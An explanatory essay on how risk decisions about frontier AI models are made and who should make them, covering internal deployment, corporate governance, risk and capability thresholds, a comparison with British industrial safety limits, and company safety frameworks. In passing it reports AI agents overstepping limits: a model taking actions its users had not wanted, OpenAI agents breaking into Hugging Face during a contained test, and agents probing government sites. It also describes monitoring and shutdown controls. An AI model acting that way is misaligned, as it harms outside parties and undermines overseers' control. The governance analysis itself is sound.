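# Who decides how much AI risk is acceptable: company control and public accountability in frontier AI development

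## The decisions at issue and the people who can make them

The term "frontier AI" covers the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These models write software, do some scientific research tasks and operate computers with little supervision. The same abilities could help a criminal break into a hospital's network or a terrorist make a pathogen, and a model may also do damage without anyone asking it to. Much of that risk falls on people who have no dealings with the company building the model and no say in whether it goes ahead.

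A risk decision is a choice about what to do with a model, made in view of the harm it could do. In the life of a frontier model there are five:

1. to start training it;
2. to use it inside the company;
3. to release it to customers or the public;
4. to restrict who may use it, or for what;
5. to pause any of these activities.

A company can hold back at any stage of training. In pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage, the model learns its basic abilities from an enormous amount of data. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later and rewards the model for completing tasks. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would begin pre-training its next flagship model in January instead of November. He wanted stronger safeguards first and denied that any incident had caused the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for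 a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). OpenAI had made a similar choice about RL in August. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones, as OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains.

Release is the decision that outsiders notice. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes it as the step that follows once a company has deemed the risk acceptable, and mentions ways to do this by degrees: gradual release, gated access, or hosted access, in which customers send requests to a server and never hold the model itself. Hosting lets a company restrict or pause the model's use later. The company gives up most of that power if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because it cannot call them back.

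A developer can restrict access to a model without planning a wider release. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) recount in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners in April 2026 and did not intend to sell it generally, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers by itself.

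OpenAI paused the use or training of its models several times in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company suspended staff access to a model built for long tasks after the model took actions its users had not wanted, and later restored limited access under closer monitoring. In August the company disclosed a two-week halt to RL training on the models it planned to release. In September it again stopped training its latest models, the second such pause in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

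### Why internal use matters as much as release

A few years ago, a company could treat release as the main decision. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) found that the approach to frontier risk OpenAI published in October 2023 governed deployment rather than the earlier decisions about training. By November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and required a safety review before a model could move from one stage to the next.

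*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) uses "internal deployment" to mean making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. The strongest model in existence is usually one that the public has not seen. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch in 2023. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. Stix and colleagues expect companies to keep a growing number of their best systems internal, perhaps permanently, because a model that speeds up AI research is worth more to its owner than to customers. Delaney and colleagues think that the internal period has become shorter for recent models, though they add that its exact length is often unknown.

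The version of a model that a company uses internally can also be more dangerous than the one it releases. Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that companies often run "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and let internal systems read the company's private code, write to parts of it and launch training runs, permissions that no customer gets. A model can also harm outside companies without being released. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, models that act on computers by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models, during what was meant to be a contained test.

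Kwon and Casper argue that if a company's best model helps design the next one, choices about its internal use determine what the public will face later, and how soon. Yet outsiders see very little of those choices. They can complain about, report on and study a released product, but they know only what the company discloses about an internal one. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data.

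OpenAI argues that limited, monitored internal use revealed failures that its earlier tests had missed, and did so while few people had access. This is a good reason to use a model internally before releasing it, but somebody must still justify the decision to begin that use.

### Who holds power, and of what kind

The chief executive makes most risk decisions, directly or through staff. The board of directors can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days. A company's legal form determines what its board may put ahead of profit, and frontier AI companies have used three legal forms.

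An ordinary company belongs to its shareholders, who elect the directors. Each director owes a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act with care and loyalty for someone else's benefit. In an ordinary American company, the beneficiaries are the company and its shareholders. Directors may turn down a profitable but dangerous product, and courts give them wide latitude, but they need to be able to defend the choice as good for the company. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, is a company of this kind.

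A public benefit corporation (PBC) is also a for-profit company with shareholders, but its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. In Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, they must also weigh the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. A board can therefore choose safety over profit, but the law seldom forces it to, because only shareholders with a large enough stake, not the people affected, can sue to enforce the balance. Anthropic is a PBC, and it has also had public shareholders since it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026.

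A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duty to its mission, and a state's attorney general usually enforces that duty. A developer can also combine legal forms. OpenAI's business, for example, is a public benefit corporation (PBC) controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board, oversees safety decisions.

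Investors and cloud suppliers hold a different kind of power, since a frontier company cannot train models without both money and computing capacity. They usually exert it through contracts and private pressure, but at least one has had a formal role. OpenAI's 2023 approach gave a role in governing frontier models to a Deployment Safety Board that it shared with Microsoft, which was then its largest investor and main supplier of computing.

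Staff can object, refuse, resign or go public, and they are hard to replace. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed a letter from staff within hours of its publication, and Fortune (2026) reported that some in the industry saw the training pauses of that period as a direct result of the letter. OpenAI gave other reasons, citing the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyberattack abilities. The letter may have contributed, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

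Legislatures, regulators and courts have different powers. A legislature can write binding rules. The website of US Representative Ted Lieu's office describes one proposed law, the AI Kill Switch Act. A regulator can do only what such rules allow, but they can allow a great deal. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, can recall a medical device or withdraw its authorisation (Rost, 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*). In the November essay, Amodei calls for a federal law under which a regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. Courts can order a company to do something or stop doing it, but only after someone with the right to sue has brought a case.

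Governments are also customers, and may want fewer restrictions on the AI they buy. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded that Anthropic allow its model Claude to be used for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department then designated the company a supply chain risk, a label normally meant for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued. Abiri (2026), who recounts the dispute in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, praises the company's resistance but concludes that limits on military use of AI should not depend on the fortitude of one chief executive.

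The public has the largest stake in these decisions but the least direct means of influencing them. People can stop buying AI products, protest, answer surveys and vote, but these actions can affect a decision about a particular model only through somebody else.

### Accountability, transparency and legitimacy

Critics of the companies often ask for "accountability", and the companies often promise it, but they mean different things by it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained that the word had become a dustbin for good intentions and gave it a narrow definition that remains useful. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a single superior, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass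 judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

The actor must be obliged to explain its conduct, or it could choose what to reveal and when. Bovens allows the obligation to be informal or even self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit. Consequences, such as a fine, a veto or a ruined reputation, need only be possible. The forum does not have to impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, may expose mismanagement and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

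Much of what companies offer falls short of this standard. When OpenAI decided in August 2026 to delay Astra, a White House official said that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On that description, the White House had no right to demand the information, and nothing suggests that it could have penalised a different decision.

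Transparency means that others can see what an actor does. Accountability requires transparency, since a forum cannot judge what it cannot see, but transparency does not require anyone to look, ask or respond. Democratic legitimacy is a right to decide that comes from the authorisation of the people whom the decision binds, or of their representatives.

A school can illustrate the difference between transparency, accountability and democratic legitimacy. Bovens mentions that inspectors in the Netherlands and Britain publish their reports on individual schools online, where any parent can compare them. Publication alone provides only transparency. Suppose a private foundation owns the school, and its trustees can summon the head teacher, question her about a bad report and dismiss her. She is accountable to the trustees, even if they publish nothing. But the parents chose neither her nor the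 trustees, so the arrangement lacks democratic legitimacy. An elected school board that met in secret would have democratic legitimacy but lack transparency.

Abiri applies the same distinction to the 79-page "constitution" that Anthropic published in January 2026 to set out the values it wants Claude to have. He finds it admirably open about the company's intentions, but says that it leaves Anthropic as the one who decides and that publishing it does not make the company answerable to the people it affects. He grants that Anthropic decides with care, but denies that this gives it the authority to decide, even if someone has to.

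Accountability, as Bovens defines it, means judging conduct after the fact. This limit matters more for frontier AI than for schools, because a judgement made after a catastrophe cannot undo the harm. Bovens's partial answer is that people who expect hard questions later tend to behave differently beforehand. That works only if they believe the forum will still exist and be strong enough to act.

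### Advising, delaying and stopping

Power that applies before the harm is therefore important. An adviser can urge a company not to proceed, but the company can proceed anyway. Outside experts who test a model are normally in this position. Someone with the power to delay can hold up a decision for a while, for instance by insisting on another test. Stop authority is the recognised power to halt training, internal use or release. It has to include a say over when the activity resumes, because if someone else can lift the halt the next day, it only delays the activity.

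OpenAI's monitoring rules of August 2026 show how the last two can be confused. When its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the company alerts its safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. This gives real power to people close to the problem, but OpenAI grants that power and can withdraw it, and the rule does not give those teams the final decision on whether the project continues.

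OpenAI later built a central system that can cut off any research model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, but the company still has to make that decision. OpenAI itself chose to halt training in September and to resume on 1 October. Anthropic will likewise judge for itself in January whether its safeguards are good enough to begin.

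Who makes each of the five decisions now, in practice as well as on paper? And who should make them, when most of the people who bear the risk have no say?

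## How a level of risk is declared acceptable

At an international summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to set thresholds beyond which they would treat a severe risk as intolerable unless it was adequately reduced. They did not say how to determine those thresholds. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) pointed out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies had begun to describe worrying abilities in their models but had set no clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. A company that releases a powerful model accepts some level of risk even if nobody there has worked out a figure.

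### From a feared harm to a decision

The risk of a harm combines its probability with its severity. A company needs six steps to set a limit on the risk it will accept and hold a model to that limit. The table shows these steps for a hypothetical company that fears its next model could help terrorists make a pathogen. Its advisers guess that some group makes a serious attempt once every ten years, and that each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, which the model would raise to 3 per cent.

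| Step | In the invented case | Fact or value judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Name a harm | A deliberate epidemic that kills at least 1,000 people | Value |
| Estimate its probability and severity | The model would add 1 in 500 a year (a tenth of an attempt each year, times 2 percentage points) | Fact, though very uncertain |
| Set a risk tolerance | The model may add at most 1 in 10,000 a year | Value |
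| Turn the tolerance into a capability threshold | A model needs safeguards if it raises an attacker's chance of success by more than 0.1 percentage points | Mostly fact |
| Test the model | Trials suggest a rise of about 2 points | Fact |
| Decide | Release it only with safeguards that remove 95 per cent of the added risk | Value, unless a fixed rule settles the matter |

Evidence can correct even bad errors in the factual steps. If intelligence agencies learned that terrorists make an attempt every year, the advisers would have to raise their estimate tenfold, to 1 in 50, whatever they thought about AI. No discovery could show in the same way that 1 in 10,000 is the right tolerance. That figure depends on how much the company values the model's benefits, the lives of strangers and the interests of people not yet born, and well-informed people can disagree about it indefinitely. Competence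 and honesty are enough to qualify someone to handle the factual steps, but the value judgements also raise the question of who is entitled to make them for everyone else.

How a company defines harm determines which risks it counts. A company that looks only twelve months ahead leaves out a weapon that takes three years to build. If it counts only direct harm, it leaves out workers who lose their jobs to AI. When each category of harm has its own limit, the total risk accepted also grows with the number of categories. American regulators of rocket launches used to apply a separate limit of 30 in a million to each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. When they merged these in 2016, they set the combined limit at 1 in 10,000, roughly the sum. Likewise, an AI company with equal limits for biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control over its models accepts a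 total risk about three times as high as each limit.

The risk estimate can also contain hidden value judgements. Since terrorists could attempt an attack without AI, Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the risk that the model adds. But the company still has to choose what to compare its model with. If it chooses a world where competitors have already released similar models, the added risk may be close to zero. Every company can reason like this, and each may then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

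Turning the tolerance into a capability threshold is harder than the table implies. A rise of 0.1 percentage points would take an attacker's chance of success from 1 to 1.1 per cent, and by ordinary statistical standards a trial would need more than 300,000 volunteers to detect the difference. The company therefore has to pick a cruder sign of danger that it can test for, such as whether the model can guide someone with basic training in biology through the hardest stages of the work. It also has to decide how much margin to leave in case that sign is unreliable. This is another value judgement, because a wider margin lets fewer dangerous models through but holds back more harmless ones.

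The final decision would be simple if the company had bound itself to a strict rule. Without one, executives may also consider the company's reputation or whether a competitor is about to release a similar model, and this discretion allows them to override a risk tolerance that someone else set.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability and severity of harm, such as the 1 in 10,000 chance per year in the invented case. A capability threshold is a stated model ability that, once reached, triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. Companies' safety frameworks have mostly used capability thresholds.

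Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they concern the harm itself. A model's ability is only a stand-in for harm, which also depends on how many criminals can use the model and how well society has prepared. Risk thresholds can also use the same unit, such as expected deaths, for very different dangers. Without a common unit, a company might set one capability threshold for cyberattacks and another for biological weapons and not notice that it was tolerating far more danger from one than from the other.

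A limit set in advance also makes it harder for a company to see an unwelcome result and then decide that the risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues concede that a company that cannot move the limit has more reason to lower its risk estimate. Nobody may notice if the estimate comes largely from expert opinion. They suggest that regulators check companies' estimates, or require companies to use outside assessors and divide a risk into separate events. One assessor might then estimate how much a model helps someone acquire a pathogen, and another how much it helps them release it, without either knowing the final figure.

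Capability thresholds are much easier to apply than risk thresholds. A company can test whether a model finds and exploits software flaws, but no test will reveal a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Until risk estimates improve, a risk threshold should inform a decision but not determine it. For instance, a company that exceeded one might have to notify its board or a regulator, which could have the power to veto the release.

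Ideally, they argue, regulators would set the risk thresholds, because regulators have more legitimacy than companies and better incentives. The point about incentives is strong, since a company collects the revenue from a release but bears only a fraction of any harm. The point about legitimacy depends on the regulator. An agency has a good claim to set such limits if an elected legislature has told it to, but a weaker one if it takes on the task by itself.

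### How Britain sets limits on industrial risk

Older industries have used risk thresholds for decades. American aviation rules, for example, set a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour on the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates risks from work, including risks to the public. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) explains how it decides which of these risks people should have to live with.

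The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) calls a risk unacceptable if it is so high that no benefit would normally justify it, and broadly acceptable if it is as low as the risks people ignore in daily life. Risks in between are "tolerable", which HSE distinguishes from acceptable. Society tolerates a risk when it is willing to live with that risk for some benefit and trusts that someone is controlling it properly, though individuals may still object.

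The upper limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable for both groups. Few industries come near the upper limits. In 1999–2000, even agriculture, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) had a death rate of about 1 in 13,000 workers.

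A company that has met the upper limit must still make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, which means adopting every further safety measure unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major hazard sites and since withdrawn, valued the prevention of one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned ten as a possible upper ratio of cost to benefit. If a new valve would prevent a tenth of a death on average over its lifetime, the benefit is worth £165,000, so a plant close to the upper limit might have to spend up to £1.65 million on the valve. Critics have called the ALARP rule vague and blamed it for stifling innovation, but it requires a company that has already met the limit to consider further safety measures. A single capability threshold does not, because an AI company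 whose model falls just short of the threshold need do nothing more.

Limits on individual risk can miss disasters. A chemical plant next to a housing estate may pose a small risk to each resident, yet one accident could kill hundreds of them. HSE therefore proposed a separate criterion for major industrial sites, under which the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

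This figure came from a political decision about Canvey Island, on the Thames, where people lived around a group of industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers judged that, after improvements, the risk was just tolerable. HSE based its criterion on the level of risk the ministers had accepted. Experts had estimated the risk, but politicians who answered to Parliament decided whether the residents should live with it. This is close to the division of labour that Koessler and colleagues want for AI.

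Although the criterion had a respectable political origin, it carried little authority to stop a site from operating. HSE told its inspectors that it was not its policy to enforce reductions in risks that were "purely societally based". If a site failed the criterion but the risk to each individual was low enough, HSE would only encourage it to improve.

HSE does not decide every case on the figures alone, either. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for companies that run adventure activities for young people, even though such activities had caused few deaths. A public consultation had confirmed that people wanted the scheme. HSE explains this by saying that society expects a very high standard of care from anyone who takes young people on such trips.

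### An illustrative comparison with AI

HSE's criterion covers accidents that kill 50 people or more. To extend it to larger disasters, HSE assumed that the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, so that frequency multiplied by deaths stays constant:

- 50 deaths × 1/5,000 a year = 0.01
- 0.01 ÷ 1,000 deaths = 1/100,000 a year

On this assumption, an accident that kills 1,000 people or more is intolerable if its probability exceeds 1 in 100,000 a year. The assumption also contains a value judgement, because it treats one accident that kills 1,000 people as no worse than twenty that kill 50 each. The Dutch nuclear regulator is more averse to large accidents. The probability it tolerates falls with the square of the number of deaths, to 1 in a billion a year for 1,000 deaths. Other limits also vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a review by Sandia National Laboratories,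 an American government laboratory, in which the upper limit for 1,000 deaths was 1 in 10,000 for transporting dangerous substances in Britain and 1 in a billion for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

Some AI researchers have published estimates far above any of these limits. Evan Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in the company's methods of controlling its models. *Who can say no?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade at over 10 per cent. If the risk is the same every year, 10 per cent over a decade is about 1 per cent a year. The extended British criterion makes an accident with 1,000 deaths intolerable at a thousandth of that frequency, and human extinction would kill about eight million times as many people.

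The comparison is only illustrative. HSE made its criterion for single industrial installations and warned that it might not apply even to a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Hubinger's figure covers AI as a whole, so it doesn't measure how much risk one company adds by releasing one model. The risk also probably varies from year to year. If the British criterion were extended to the whole human population, the limit would be about 1 in 800 billion a year, and no developer could show that it had met it.

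Hubinger's figure is also a personal judgement. A colleague who thought the risk a thousand times smaller would put it exactly at the British limit for 1,000 deaths, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes against which to check either estimate. The comparison still shows how differently AI development and chemical plants are regulated. If a chemical company's own safety staff published such an estimate for one of its plants, HSE's rules would not allow the plant to keep running as it was, whatever its benefits.

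### What experts think about thresholds

Three researchers made the argument for risk thresholds, and later work has tested how widely other people share it. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed experts in September and October 2024. The team came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the University of Oxford and OECD.AI, the AI policy platform of the OECD, an international organisation of mostly rich countries. They invited 379 people, most from OECD.AI's network of experts, and 166 took part. Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though many skipped some. The team also ran an online public consultation with open questions, in which 45 people took part.

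Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model exceeds a threshold (an average of 1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They firmly rejected letting companies alone set thresholds (−1.43) and were almost as negative about leaving the task to companies for now and to governments later (−1.03).

Respondents did not want governments to set thresholds alone either (−0.42). They preferred panels that bring together governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). This goes further than Koessler and colleagues, who would let regulators consult the public but see regulators as the natural body to set the limit. Respondents were less keen to hear from the general public (0.66) than from academic and research institutions (1.43), perhaps because they were experts themselves.

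Respondents were most divided over training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Regulators can measure it easily, and the EU's AI Act uses it to pick out models for closer attention, but it is a poor guide to danger. Private-sector respondents leaned against using it to select models for further scrutiny (−0.17), while the others were in favour (0.79). Private-sector respondents were also less supportive of requiring companies to notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.5 against 1.33).

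Respondents were also uncertain about when a threshold should stop a company. They wanted thresholds that governments could enforce (1.46), but on average they were neutral (0.00) about a strict rule against releasing a model that exceeds a risk threshold. They were more willing to stop a company when a model crosses a "red line", an ability so dangerous that no safeguard would make it acceptable, and wanted the company to then pause development and deployment (1.27). In March 2024, scientists from China and the West had proposed several red lines, including an AI system that can copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or carry out a seriously damaging cyberattack by itself.

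These results are a useful guide to expert opinion in late 2024, but the sample was small and the team did not ask directly whether thresholds are a good idea. Most of the 45 people in the consultation heard about it through a blog post, email or LinkedIn, so they are not a representative sample of the public.

### Whether anyone can quantify the risk

Respondents also agreed that a lack of reliable methods for estimating risk makes risk thresholds hard to set and apply (1.23). One participant in the consultation complained that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". If so, a threshold may make a guess look precise.

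Koessler and colleagues accept much of this objection. There have been few serious AI incidents, so analysts have to rely on models and expert opinion, and researchers still don't understand well why AI systems fail. A company knows what its model can do, but it knows less than a government about who might want to misuse it. In the invented case, the company's advisers could easily be wrong by a factor of ten about how often terrorists try to make a pathogen, and they would have no way to check.

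Even so, a rough estimate can be good enough in a clear case. The advisers put the added risk at 1 in 500 a year, against a limit of 1 in 10,000. If they had overstated it tenfold, the true figure would be 1 in 5,000, and the model would still exceed the limit. If they had estimated 1 in 8,000, the same uncertainty would have left it unclear whether the model exceeded the limit. Because of this uncertainty, Koessler and colleagues do not want a risk threshold to settle decisions alone, and they urge companies and regulators to collect data on near misses and small-scale harm.

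Regulators also limit some risks they cannot quantify. For many chemicals, HSE lacked the data to estimate how likely a given exposure was to cause cancer or asthma. If studies had found a level of exposure that did no harm, HSE took the highest such level and adjusted it to allow for uncertainty. If scientists could not identify a safe level, it set a maximum that even the workplaces where exposure was hardest to control could reasonably achieve, and required employers to keep exposure as far below it as was practicable. A capability threshold is similar, because a company can test for an ability without knowing the odds of disaster. But toxicologists can study the effects of small doses before setting a limit, whereas AI developers may have to choose a threshold for an ability that no model has yet had.

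Deciding without numbers still requires a value judgement. A company that cannot tell whether its model adds a risk of 1 in 500 or 1 in 50,000 must either release it or hold it back. HSE's general approach is that uncertainty does not justify failing to take precautions, and that when the possible consequences are bad enough, they may deserve more weight than the probability. People who expect great benefits from AI may find this too cautious, since delay also has drawbacks. Better estimates would narrow that disagreement but could not end it. As Koessler and colleagues observe, companies already make these judgements implicitly when they decide which models to develop and release.

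## How a company decides whether to train or release a model

Companies put part of this reasoning in writing in safety frameworks, which link capability thresholds to safeguards and to a procedure for deciding what to do when a model reaches a threshold. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) counted thirteen organisations that had published one by October 2025. The best known are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. All three leave the decision with the company, but they differ in who inside the company can object and how easily it can change the rules.

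### From test result to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

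Suppose tests show that a new model has reached the High threshold in biology. OpenAI's staff pass the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own safety leaders, which recommends safeguards and judges whether they are good enough. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, makes the decision and can reject the group's advice. The SSC oversees the process, and the board can reverse the outcome. The public usually learns of the result when the model comes out. The advisory group also sends changes to the framework to the chief executive, so he has the main say over the thresholds he applies.

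OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that its decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the SSC. The word "may" leaves room for decisions that neither body examines.

The framework is also vague about how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works. For this reason, a 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concluded that the framework was not much of a commitment. A filter that blocks 90 per cent of requests for help with a pathogen and one that blocks 99.9 per cent could both pass if the chief executive thought them sufficient.

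In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded in July the preparedness team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). That same week the company said it was rewriting its preparedness framework, but on 1 September it was still using the April 2025 version to rate a new model.

OpenAI keeps a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how it complies with Californian and European law. When it published this document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach and included practices beyond what the law required. The company could legally drop one of those practices, although doing so would break a promise.

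The version of Anthropic's policy that applied through most of 2025 gave the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They had to read one report on what the model could do and another on its safeguards, and to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have a say in electing directors. Only the board could amend the policy, after consulting the trustees. This arrangement was stronger than OpenAI's because the chief executive could not change the rules without the board's approval.

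Anthropic has revised safety promises that became inconvenient. In 2023 it graded its safeguards by "AI Safety Level" and promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had not kept this promise. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for level 4. But the company had also promised to define in advance the tests that would warn of a model approaching level 4, and it had not done so. The main list of revisions did not mention the change, which appeared only in a marked-up PDF.

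Google DeepMind tests its models for signs that they are nearing what it calls a "critical capability level". If a model shows these signs, the company draws up a response plan for its internal councils to approve. It says it aims to inform governments if a model poses a serious risk to public safety that the company has not reduced. The company's framework names no individual who decides, so an outsider would not know whom to ask why a model was released.

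### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

Several frameworks allow a company to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found explicit or implied provisions of this kind at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

Anthropic's provision began as a narrow exception. Its 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, Anthropic could loosen them if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI had no such provision in 2023 but added one in April 2025. Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that its adoption of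 some safeguards might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September, but can still adjust its security if a model is no more capable than public models with weaker security.

Anthropic's justification was that if a competitor has already released a dangerous model without proper safeguards, relaxing Anthropic's own safeguards would add little risk. OpenAI says a competitor's weak safeguards limit how much its own can achieve. This reasoning is sound in some cases. If anyone can download a model that explains how to make a pathogen, a terrorist whom ChatGPT turns away will use that model instead, so the refusal protects hardly anyone.

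OpenAI also attaches conditions. It must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the competitor, and share information to support its claim. Anthropic said it would press the US government to act on the overall risk.

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can tell when the argument for lowering their safeguards in response to a competitor applies. A company would first have to establish that the competitor's model had passed the threshold. In 2025, Anthropic could not say for certain whether its own model, Claude Opus 4, had passed the threshold that required level 3 safeguards. The company would also have to establish that the competitor's safeguards were weaker, but companies keep some safeguards secret. If it overestimated the competitor's model or underestimated the competitor's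 safeguards, it would lower its own safeguards without good reason, and a third company could then cite its example to justify doing the same.

Even a company with perfect information could increase the total risk. Some harms grow with the number of users. Suppose one user in a million is seriously harmed by following a badly safeguarded model's medical advice. A competitor with a million users would harm one person, and a company with 200 million users that copied its safeguards would harm 200. Criminals could also combine two models with different strengths to do something that neither model could do alone.

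Small increases can add up as well. Six companies might each consider a 5 per cent rise in total risk too small to matter. If each relaxed its safeguards twice, raising total risk by 5 per cent each time, the total would rise by about 80 per cent without any company breaking its own rule. GovAI's researchers also warn of a sudden collapse, in which one company abandons its safeguards and many others follow at once.

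They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The comparison is a little unfair, since an airline's precautions protect its own passengers whatever other airlines do, whereas a safeguard against terrorists may achieve nothing if they can use another company's model. The comparison works much better for harms to a company's own users, such as bad medical advice, and the case for these provisions is weak there.

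### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its original policy, Anthropic also made a more demanding promise, which was to pause development if it could not make its next models safe enough. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic now publishes risk reports and a roadmap of its planned safety work, but it no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

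Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company would not help anyone by stopping training while competitors continued. If careful developers drop out, the least careful ones set the pace. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, found the change understandable but took it as a sign that methods of controlling the risk were not keeping up with the technology. He also worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that would set off an alarm.

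Amodei's case for staying in the race depends on influencing other companies as well as competing with them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. After a few of these conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practices. He thinks this works best for the company in the lead, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

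The new pledge does not require Anthropic to pause when it lacks a significant lead, which is when a pause is most likely to put it behind its competitors. A company with a long lead could stop for a few months and still be ahead. Amodei himself says the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so Anthropic will seldom be sure of having a significant lead.

Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Amodei would find this out. Anthropic's old promise at least tied a pause to thresholds it had published, while this one depends on the company changing its mind.

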